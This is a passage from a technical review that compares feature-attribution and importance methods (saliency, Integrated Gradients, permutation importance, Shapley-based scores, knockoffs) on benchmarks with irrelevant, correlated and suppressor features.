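| Network | Background | Position | Accuracy | Saliency | DeepLift | Integrated Gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Noise | Centre | 83% | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| DenseNet121 | Noise | Random | 82% | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| DenseNet121 | Flowers | Centre | 86% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| DenseNet121 | Flowers | Random | 84% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
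| Transformer | Noise | Centre | 53% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Transformer | Noise | Random | 17% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Transformer | Flowers | Centre | 54% | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Transformer | Flowers | Random | 14% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

A single error can lower the score sharply. If a method ranks every pixel correctly except one in a corner of the image, the rectangle stretches to that corner and the score for a central picture drops from 1 to about 0.06. A rectangle around the whole image scores 0.02, as most methods did on two older networks that never learned the task. A score of 0.74 means the top pixels fit in a rectangle only about 37 pixels wide.

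This matters for the transformer with a central picture on noise. Saliency scored only 0.20, but ablation scored 0.71, so the output must have depended mainly on the picture. A few background pixels with steep slopes would be enough to explain the low saliency score. Position had a much larger effect on this network's accuracy. The transformer cuts the image into 49 squares, and a central picture fills exactly one of them, while a picture at a random position usually spreads over four. Shi and colleagues trained all the networks from scratch for 30 epochs (passes through the data), so the low accuracies are little evidence of how well-trained transformers would perform.

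Shi and colleagues conclude that saliency almost always beats the other methods. That holds for the convolutional networks when the picture moves around, but not when it stays in the centre. With centred pictures, ablation scored higher in nine of the 12 comparisons using networks that had learned the task. Ablation removes whole patches rather than single pixels, which Shi and colleagues suggest helps with structured backgrounds such as flowers.

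The audio version gives clearer evidence that the methods differ. Each recording had ten channels, with a spoken command in one and noise or rainforest sounds in the other nine. A convolutional network recognised 81% of the commands against random noise. The speech channel received 64% of the total saliency and 54% of the ablation score, but only 30% of the DeepLift score and 26% of Integrated Gradients. An even spread would have given it 10%. All four figures come from the same network, so overfitting can't explain why they differ.

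Shi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the zero baseline, or the unrealistic recordings along the path from silence to the actual sound. Another likely cause is that DeepLift and Integrated Gradients multiply by the input's value, so the many near-silent moments in speech get almost no attribution, whereas the noise is loud throughout.

### Eliminating inputs with a network

The same paper adapts recursive feature elimination, an older procedure for models with readable coefficients, to neural networks:

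1. Train a network on the current inputs.
2. Score every input on validation rows with one of the attribution methods.
3. Remove a fixed share of the inputs, such as the lowest-scoring half.
4. Repeat until the chosen number of inputs is left.

Retraining gives the network a chance to fit less noise each time, but an input removed in an early round can't return.

Shi and colleagues tried this on data from a Santander bank competition, with 369 features and 6,016 customers, half of them dissatisfied. They reduced the features to three. With ablation, Integrated Gradients or DeepLift, the procedure predicted better than the usual version with a linear model, a support vector machine or a decision tree. Because a neural network may be a better predictor whichever features it uses, they also trained networks on the features that the other models had selected. The new procedure still predicted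 better than networks trained on the linear model's or the support vector machine's features, but networks trained on the decision tree's features did about as well, and better once few features were left.

Saliency did best on the formulas but is not listed among the methods that did consistently well here. This may be because saliency uses the slope, which doesn't take into account how much a feature varies. The features in this dataset were scaled to the same range, but a column that is almost always zero can still have a steep slope.

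On five of the formulas, the procedure found more of the true inputs than the older version and had lower errors, but it took much longer to run.

### Networks that never found the signal

*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from the year before ChaosMining, shows more clearly what happens when the network itself fails. It uses 1,000 generated rows with between 2 and 2,048 uniformly distributed features. In one dataset, the class depends on whether two of the features place a point on a ring. In another, called XOR, it depends on whether exactly one of two features is above its midpoint. The remaining features are decoys.

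The table shows the share of the two relevant features that each method ranked in its top two, averaged over all dataset sizes. A random ranking would average 18%, mostly because any ranking scores 100% when there are only two features.

| Ranking | Ring | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 18% |
| Saliency | 26% | 54% |
| Integrated Gradients | 24% | 53% |
| DeepLift | 24% | 53% |
| Feature ablation | 25% | 55% |
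| Permutation importance | 26% | 53% |
| LassoNet | 35% | 82% |
| Random forest, impurity importance | 100% | 55% |

On the ring, saliency was only slightly better than chance. The main cause was the networks, whose own predictions were close to guessing once there were more than 32 features. Passemiers and colleagues applied ten attribution methods to the standard network, and all scored between 23% and 27%, even though some use gradients and others remove or shuffle inputs. A flaw in one method's formula would not affect all the others. They think it very likely that some of the networks underfitted or overfitted.

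The forest found the ring easily because each of the two features is informative by itself. In XOR, the two features are informative only together, so a first split on either one doesn't help a tree. LassoNet, a network that penalises the use of inputs during training and sets the penalty's strength by cross-validation, did best on XOR. This again suggests that a network trained on few rows needs an added constraint to ignore decoys. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (2026) also uses XOR data with known noise features, to test the weights an added layer gives to a network's inputs.

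### Null blocks in images

Shah and colleagues examined the opposite case, networks that classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Each image stacked two blocks in random order, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square patch with two diagonals. The digit determines the class, and the patch, which they call the null block, carries no information about it. To check whether the networks used the null block, they set all its pixels to zero, and almost no predictions changed. Yet the gradients highlighted the null block as well as the digit.

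In new networks trained on images with the digit always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. These networks classified about 55% of images correctly when the digit moved to the bottom, so they had learned to ignore that half. In the original networks, both halves mattered because either could contain the digit. The gradient at the null block shows how the output would change if the block's pixels started to look like a digit. This describes the network correctly but misleads anyone who wants to know which pixels led to a particular prediction.

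The check may also have been too coarse. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of an image) and three other methods also highlighted the null block. One of the three, occlusion, blanks out small patches and measures how much the output changes, so blanking parts of the null block must have changed the network's output, though rarely by enough to change the predicted class. Training the networks on images altered to fool them largely stopped nearly all the methods from highlighting the null block.

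Unlike a null block, a random probe doesn't contain the signal in any row. Shah and colleagues' theory also covers this case. They divide each input into blocks, with the signal in a random block of the first half and only noise in the second half. For an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, they prove that there is an ideal classifier whose gradient is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on the second. The proof assumes very weak noise (less than 1% of the signal's strength when there are ten blocks), so it doesn't rule out a nonzero gradient for a probe that a real network has fitted by chance.

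### Pasted objects

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes. Every object appeared equally often in every scene, so the objects gave no information about which scene was shown. Yang and Kim trained a network to recognise the scene, then tested whether it needed the objects. When they removed the objects, accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

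An attribution method should therefore give the object less credit than the piece of scenery it covers. Plain gradients and GradCAM did this most often, while random regions would pass about half of the time. The check shows that the network didn't need the objects, but not that they had no effect on its output. Removing the object made the network more confident in at least 79.5% of the images it had classified correctly, so some credit for the objects may be accurate.

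Another of their experiments avoids this problem by varying how useful the object is. They pasted a dog into every bamboo forest image and into the images of none, some or all of the nine other kinds of scene. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When at least seven of the ten kinds of scene had dogs, removing it changed that accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. GradCAM attributed less importance to the dog as the network relied on it less. Guided Backpropagation is at fault here because it highlighted the dog's edges almost regardless of how much the network relied on the dog.

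Yang and Kim also altered the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's output. Apart from plain gradients and GradCAM, most methods still gave the region much more credit with the dog than without it in over 80% of images. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because parts of the dog could have raised the output while others lowered it by the same amount. Backgrounds correlated with the object create another problem, suppressor variables, which *XAI-TRIS* (2023) tests and the next section covers.

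### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are newer transformers that developers train once on a large collection of tables, rather than from random weights for each dataset. To make predictions for a new table, such a model takes the labelled rows as part of its input and keeps its weights fixed. A probe in the new table therefore has no weights of its own that training could leave at random values, but the model can still treat a chance association in the labelled rows as real.

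Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN, a model trained on millions of synthetic datasets. They gave it 1,500 labelled rows with two informative features and added random columns to increase the total number of features from 4 to 512. Its ability to separate the two classes stayed high throughout. With six random columns, its ROC-AUC, the probability of scoring a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.974.

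They also measured attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different columns. The two informative features ranked first and second in every test with random columns. In the dataset with six random columns, those columns also had negligible SHAP importance.

Noise columns can receive most of the attention in total even when the informative columns rank well. Hu and Ghelichi report that attention differed from an even spread by a divergence of more than 0.2. With 512 features, a divergence of 0.2 could mean that each informative column received about 25 times as much attention as a noise column, while the 510 noise columns together received about 90% of the total.

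Attention also doesn't establish how much a column affects the output. The stable accuracy suggests that the random columns did little harm, but Hu and Ghelichi didn't redraw them to see whether individual predictions changed, or compute gradients. Two features that separate the classes this well are also easy to find, so a weaker signal among the same 510 random columns would be a harder test.

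## Irrelevant features that are correlated with relevant ones

Most of the probes so far were independent of both the real features and the outcome, but irrelevant columns in real datasets seldom are. Raskutti and colleagues examined 300 molecular measurements from 461 breast tumours, and half of the measurements had a correlation of at least 0.72 with another. A gene that has nothing to do with the type of tumour will therefore often be correlated with one that does. An importance method can give an independent probe a score of zero and still give such a gene a high score.

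### Rows that could not exist

Shuffling a feature that is independent of the others, such as a probe, produces rows that look like the old ones. If the feature depends on the others, some of the new rows combine values that never occur together. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces rows for pregnant men. The model then has to extrapolate, or predict for cases unlike any it was trained on.

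In one example, a random forest is trained on 200 rows with two features, x1 and x2, that range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. The outcome is x1 plus a little noise, so x2 is irrelevant once x1 is known. The training rows lie along the diagonal of a square, and shuffling x2 scatters them over the whole square. Shuffling might move a row from x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.9 to x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, where there are almost no training rows nearby. The leaf it lands in therefore contains training rows from farther away. In some trees those rows have high values of both features, and in others they have low values of both. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so its prediction falls well below the correct value of 0.9, and the change counts toward x2's importance.

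Relevant features can gain undeserved credit in the same way. Hooker and Mentch also simulated 2,000 rows with ten features in a linear formula. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 had coefficients of 1, as did three independent features. Forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and frequently above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression ranked all ten correctly, because a straight line continues in the same direction where there are no data. The neural networks' weakness, which the forests did not share, was that networks trained on similar data agreed along the diagonal but varied widely away from it. These erratic predictions raised the error after shuffling.

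Shuffling can also make an irrelevant column look important in a linear model, if that column is nearly identical to another. Reyero Lobo and colleagues discuss an example from Ewald and colleagues' guide in which two irrelevant, almost equal columns enter a fitted model as 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. In real rows the two terms nearly cancel, so they barely affect the predictions. Shuffling x1 stops them from cancelling, and if both columns have a variance of 1, the squared error rises by 2 × 0.36², or about 0.26. That is 13 times the training score of the independent probe in the earlier linear example.

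The largest distortions come from *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, in which Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to 506 records of Boston house prices. Shuffling the column for large-lot zoning raised the squared error by about 220, while predicting the average price for every house would give a squared error of just 84. Interventional SHAP also mixes columns from different rows. For a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), for which the regression predicted 6.0, the property tax rate received a SHAP value of 448, and one of the predictions behind that value was about −1,000. A random forest fitted to the same records was much less affected, presumably because it averages training outcomes and so cannot predict a price outside their range.

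### Keeping the new rows realistic

One remedy is to replace a feature's values only with values that fit the rest of the row. Borgonovo and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Convert every column to normal scores, which means giving each value the standard normal value of the same rank.
2. Predict the chosen column's scores from the other columns.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
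4. Convert the results back to the original scale by rank.

The last step keeps every new value within the observed range. The new rows provably have the same distribution as the old ones if the columns depend on each other in the way correlated normal variables do (a Gaussian copula). In the Boston data, the procedure lowered the zoning column's importance from about 220 to 0.72.

Another remedy is to retrain the model after deleting or shuffling the column, so that the model is scored only on real combinations of feature values. Hooker and Mentch compared several versions of this approach and conditional shuffling. All of them ranked the features similarly and gave correlated features lower scores, since each provides some of the same information as the other.

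Which ranking is correct depends on the standard used. Hooker and Mentch judge ordinary permutation importance against the coefficients, so the correlated pair should tie with the three independent features. Borgonovo and colleagues use the same ten-feature formula but count only what a feature adds to the others. By that standard, each feature in the pair should score 0.033, less than the 0.044 for a feature with half the coefficient. A third method they propose moves a feature only a short distance from its real value and measures how steeply the prediction changes. It ranks the pair level with the other three, as the coefficients do. The choice of standard doesn't matter for an irrelevant feature, because its coefficient and its unique contribution are both zero.

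Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a way to check whether a forest is extrapolating before using a slower method. They add an independent probe, a column of uniform random numbers, but don't use its importance score. After training the forest, they shuffle one feature and measure each shuffled row's average distance from the training rows in the leaves where it lands. They then repeat the measurement with only the probe shuffled, which creates no unrealistic combinations, and test whether the two sets of distances differ.

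With 500 rows and eight features, the test gave p-values of 0.0002 or less for two features with a correlation of 0.75, and median p-values well above 0.5 for the independent features. It also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of the same random angle. These have a correlation of zero, but each nearly determines the other, so a check of correlations alone would miss the dependence. The test missed most of the weaker dependence in a group of features with correlations of 0.25, though the permutation scores of those features were hardly inflated.

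With 50 to 150 rows, the test lost its ability to detect dependent features as the number of columns rose from 10 to 250, because distances become more alike in higher dimensions. Foote and Krizanc suggest first compressing the columns into a few combinations, but this gives the analyst importance scores for the combinations instead of the original genes.

### Whether more data solves the problem

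Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend using permutation importance on correlated data. The best possible predictor doesn't depend on a feature that is irrelevant given the others, so shuffling that feature doesn't change the predictions, even when it creates unrealistic rows. The feature's score should therefore be close to zero for a model close to the best predictor. They tested this with up to 14 kinds of model in eight simulated settings, most with correlations as high as 0.9. The irrelevant features' scores were negligible, apart from small positive ones for neural networks and nearest-neighbour models in some highly correlated settings.

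This is compatible with Hooker and Mentch's results. Their irrelevant but correlated feature appeared in a dataset of only 200 rows. In their larger simulations, the correlated features were relevant and stayed overrated even with 5,000 rows. So overrating irrelevant features seems to be mainly a small-sample error, while misranking relevant ones can persist in much larger samples. An analyst with one dataset can't easily tell whether it is large enough. Conditional shuffling gives some protection because, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain, it scores an irrelevant feature near zero if either the prediction model or the model that generates the replacement values is accurate.

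### Credit for shared information

Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible rows because they only fill in values that fit the known ones. But they give nonzero importance to irrelevant features that are correlated with relevant ones, and more data doesn't help. Reyero Lobo and colleagues demonstrate this with two normally distributed features that have a correlation of 0.6. The outcome is a multiple of one feature and doesn't depend on the other. They trained gradient boosting models on 10,000 samples, repeated this 100 times, and scored the features with the conditional version of SAGE, which divides up the reduction in error. The irrelevant feature's score was clearly above zero.

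The size of the score follows from the Shapley formula. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1.

| Features known | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Irrelevant feature only | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| Relevant feature only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The irrelevant feature explains 0.36 of the variance if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second. Its score is the average, 0.18, and the relevant feature gets the other 0.82. With a correlation of 0.9, the irrelevant feature would get 0.405, while an independent probe would get zero. A probe test would therefore pass a method that gives about 40% of the credit to an irrelevant feature.

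A better test uses a probe that is correlated with real features. For a dataset of bike rentals, Reyero Lobo and colleagues built a column with a correlation of 0.9 to a weighted sum of the real features. It adds no information about rentals once those features are known. Conditional SAGE generally gave the column some importance, as did a score based on how well each feature predicts by itself. Permutation importance gave it zero, with no sign of harm from extrapolation. Removal importance should also be zero, but the scores varied so much between retrainings that they often weren't.

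They built this column because their first choice of irrelevant feature was the year of the rental, which they conceded might be important. They had argued that it was unimportant because most methods gave it a score near zero. Hooker and Mentch analysed records from the same source and suggested that leaving out the year could harm later analysis. A constructed column is certain to be irrelevant, as an ordinary probe is.

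Crediting a feature for information it shares with another can be reasonable. Reyero Lobo and colleagues, whose minimal axiom rules this out, give the example of a house's floor area and number of rooms. Someone who wants to know what each adds to the other should discount the overlap, but someone who wants to know which features are useful predictors may not want to, because both are. In the leukaemia experiment described earlier, sharing the credit helped to recover true genes. A cheap blood test that tracks an expensive scan may also deserve credit, even if it adds nothing for patients who have had the scan.

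Even so, 0.18 is a poor answer to any of these questions. The irrelevant feature explains 0.36 of the variance by itself but no additional variance once the other feature is included. An analyst needs the first number to choose a substitute for an expensive measurement and the second to decide whether to collect both features. Reporting both numbers would be more useful than reporting their average.

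### Features that cancel noise

A feature can also improve predictions even though it is unrelated to the outcome, in which case it is called a suppressor variable. *XAI-TRIS* gives the example of a photograph's background, which may contain no information about the object in front of it but shows how bright the lighting was. A model can use this to correct the object's brightness.

A small linear model shows the effect. The outcome y is the object's true brightness, and l is the lighting. The two are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The photograph provides two features:

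object = y + l

background = l.

The best predictor is object − background, which equals y exactly. It gives the background a weight of −1, as large as the object's, although the background has no correlation with y. Without the background, the best predictor is half of the object's value, and its mean squared error is 0.5. The scores for the perfect model are as follows:

| Score | Object | Background |
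|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.71 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP (interventional) | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Removal importance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If the lighting varied three times as much, the permutation scores would be 20 for the object and 18 for the background, so the background can come arbitrarily close to matching the object. A shuffled copy of the background would score zero, because it can't cancel the lighting. The background would score well above any number of probes, so a procedure such as Boruta would keep it, which is correct if the aim is prediction.

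Whether the background's score is correct depends on how irrelevance is defined. The background is marginally null, like each of the two coins in the earlier example, and causally null, since changing the lighting doesn't change the object. But it isn't conditionally null, so the minimal axiom requires a nonzero score. *XAI-TRIS* requires a score of zero, because it counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome or linked to it by the design of the data. This stricter rule suits a doctor who would take a highlighted region of a scan for a sign of disease, but not an engineer who needs to know that the classifier will fail if someone crops the background.

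*XAI-TRIS* applies the stricter rule to images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains T-shaped or L-shaped patterns on a background, and the correct explanation highlights only pixels that belong to the patterns. In the simplest of the four tasks, the class depends on which shape is present. In XOR, the hardest to explain with single pixels, the class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel next to a pattern indicates how much noise there is inside the pattern, which makes that pixel a suppressor.

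The study compared 16 explanation methods on three kinds of classifier, using tasks where the average test accuracy was at least 80%. In most cases the methods gave less accurate explanations with smoothed noise than with independent noise. In the XOR task and another where the shapes moved and rotated, a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the classifier beat nearly all of them on smoothed backgrounds. Two methods designed partly to deal with suppressors, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, did best in XOR but poorly when the shapes moved.

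The comparison between backgrounds isn't entirely fair, because the researchers adjusted the strength of the patterns to make each task solvable. In the simplest task, the patterns were weaker on smoothed noise, with a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.03. Weaker patterns may have made the explanations worse regardless of suppressors. The weight was the same for both kinds of noise only in XOR.

The accuracies nevertheless suggest that the classifiers did use the background. In the simplest task, logistic regression classified 89.7% of images correctly with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the patterns were weaker with smoothed noise. The classifier would do better with smoothed noise if it subtracted the noise in nearby pixels. If so, many of the attributions that *XAI-TRIS* counts as false accurately describe the classifiers.

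### Copies, proxies and mediators in one set of simulations

Raskutti and colleagues tested a wide range of methods on ten artificial datasets, each with six structured features and 12 columns of independent noise. They ran each design seven times with 50, 500 and 5,000 rows. The noise columns were easier to handle than the structured features, several of which were irrelevant by one definition and relevant by another. The methods disagreed about those features. The table shows the results for a numerical outcome and 500 rows.

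| Feature in question | Methods that credited it | Methods that gave it little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: closely follows a relevant feature but is not in the formula | Correlation | Lasso, knockoffs |
| Mediated feature: affects the outcome only through later features in a chain | Correlation, SAGE | MinShap |
| Redundant copy: nearly equal to another feature, with both in the formula | Permutation importance, Integrated Gradients, impurity importance; knockoffs to a lesser extent | Lasso, removal importance |
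| Squared proxy: already contains the square that a linear model needs | Lasso | Permutation importance, Integrated Gradients |

Some of the good results were guaranteed, because permutation importance and Integrated Gradients were applied to the true formula instead of a fitted model, and the formula never uses a proxy or an early link in a chain. The results for copies are more informative, because the formula uses both copies. Crediting both is correct as a description of the formula but wrong as an estimate of what would be lost by removing one of them.

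Removal importance missed real signals in that dataset. Deleting one copy barely raises the error while the other remains, so all six structured features scored about as low as the noise columns. It also failed when the outcome depended only on products of pairs of features. In principle, deleting either feature in a pair should raise the error a lot, but the gradient boosting models hadn't learned the interactions well enough from 500 rows.

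MinShap, a recent variant of the Shapley value, avoids undeserved credit by replacing the average with a minimum. If V(S) is the predictive value of the features in the set S,

MinShap_j = min [V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S)],

where the minimum is over all sets S that leave out feature j. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the irrelevant feature adds 0.36 by itself and nothing after the relevant one, so its score is zero. The relevant feature adds at least 0.64. In the lighting example, the background adds nothing by itself, so it also gets zero, while the object gets 0.5. MinShap would therefore satisfy the rule in *XAI-TRIS* in this case, though at the price of violating the minimal axiom.

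Taking the minimum also gives a score of zero to features that matter only in combination, because each adds nothing without its partner. MinShap's guarantee assumes that a feature that adds nothing to a small set will add nothing to a larger one, and interactions violate that assumption. In the simulations, MinShap gave zero to every feature in both datasets that consisted only of interactions. It also gave zero to every feature in the dataset with proxies, even though the relevant features there had small unique contributions. Random errors in estimating many small differences probably pushed the lowest of them down to zero.

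On the tumour data, MinShap gave all 300 measurements an importance of zero, although a random forest could distinguish the two tumour types fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.77. An independent probe would also have scored zero, so MinShap would have passed a probe test without identifying any relevant measurements.

### Knockoffs as correlated probes

Shuffling a feature destroys its correlations with the other features, so the analyst can instead use a knockoff, which is a copy that keeps them. The analyst generates one knockoff for each feature without using the outcome. Swapping any of the original features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the originals and knockoffs unchanged.

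In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the irrelevant feature's knockoff must also have a correlation of 0.6 with the relevant feature. The knockoff is then just as good as the irrelevant feature at predicting the outcome. Any credit that a method gives for shared information goes to both equally, on average, and cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. The selection works like this:

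1. Train a model on the originals and the knockoffs together.
2. For each feature, subtract the knockoff's importance from the original's to get W_j. A common choice of importance is the absolute size of the lasso coefficient.
3. Choose the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (the number with W_j ≥ t) is at most q, the acceptable share of false discoveries.
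4. Select the features with W_j ≥ t.

If a feature is conditionally null, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many null features have large positive ones. If 15 features score above 0.5 and two score below −0.5, the estimate is 3/15, or 20%, because the method adds one to the negative count. As Raskutti and colleagues explain, selecting features at a threshold where this estimate is at most q keeps the expected share of conditionally null features among those selected to at most q, even in small samples. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but an inaccurate model will find fewer relevant features. Because of the added one, the rule selects either at least ten features or none when q is 10%.

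The swap condition makes knockoffs less useful when correlations are strong. If two normal features have a correlation of 0.6 and are treated alike, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.2 with its own original. If the features have a correlation of 0.9, that minimum rises to 0.8, so even a relevant feature can do only slightly better than its knockoff. This is probably why knockoffs found far fewer true features as correlations increased in Sinha and colleagues' simulations. More rows help. In the dataset with proxies, Raskutti and colleagues found that knockoffs separated relevant features from their proxies better as the sample grew, while simple correlation never did.

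The guarantee also depends on how well the analyst knows the distribution of the features, which usually has to be estimated. Suppose a poorly made knockoff has a correlation of only 0.4 with the relevant feature, instead of 0.6. If the importance score includes information shared with the relevant feature, the irrelevant original will tend to score higher than its knockoff, and will do so more consistently with more data. A knockoff with no correlation to the relevant feature is no better than a shuffled copy.

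Borgonovo and colleagues use knockoffs differently, as realistic replacement values for permutation importance. They generate the knockoffs after the same conversion to normal scores, and their proof again assumes a Gaussian copula. In the Boston data, this method lowered the zoning column's importance only from 220 to 54, while shuffling prediction errors gave 0.72, which suggests that many of the replacement rows were still unrealistic. Foote and Krizanc's sine and cosine would be harder still, because the normal scores of the two features are uncorrelated. A Gaussian method would treat the features as independent and generate pairs of values that no angle could produce.

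An analyst can check for such failures before looking at any importance scores by training a classifier to distinguish rows in which some original features have been swapped with their knockoffs from rows left unswapped. If the classifier can tell them apart, the swap condition doesn't hold. Failure to tell them apart is weaker evidence that the condition holds, because the classifier may have missed a difference.
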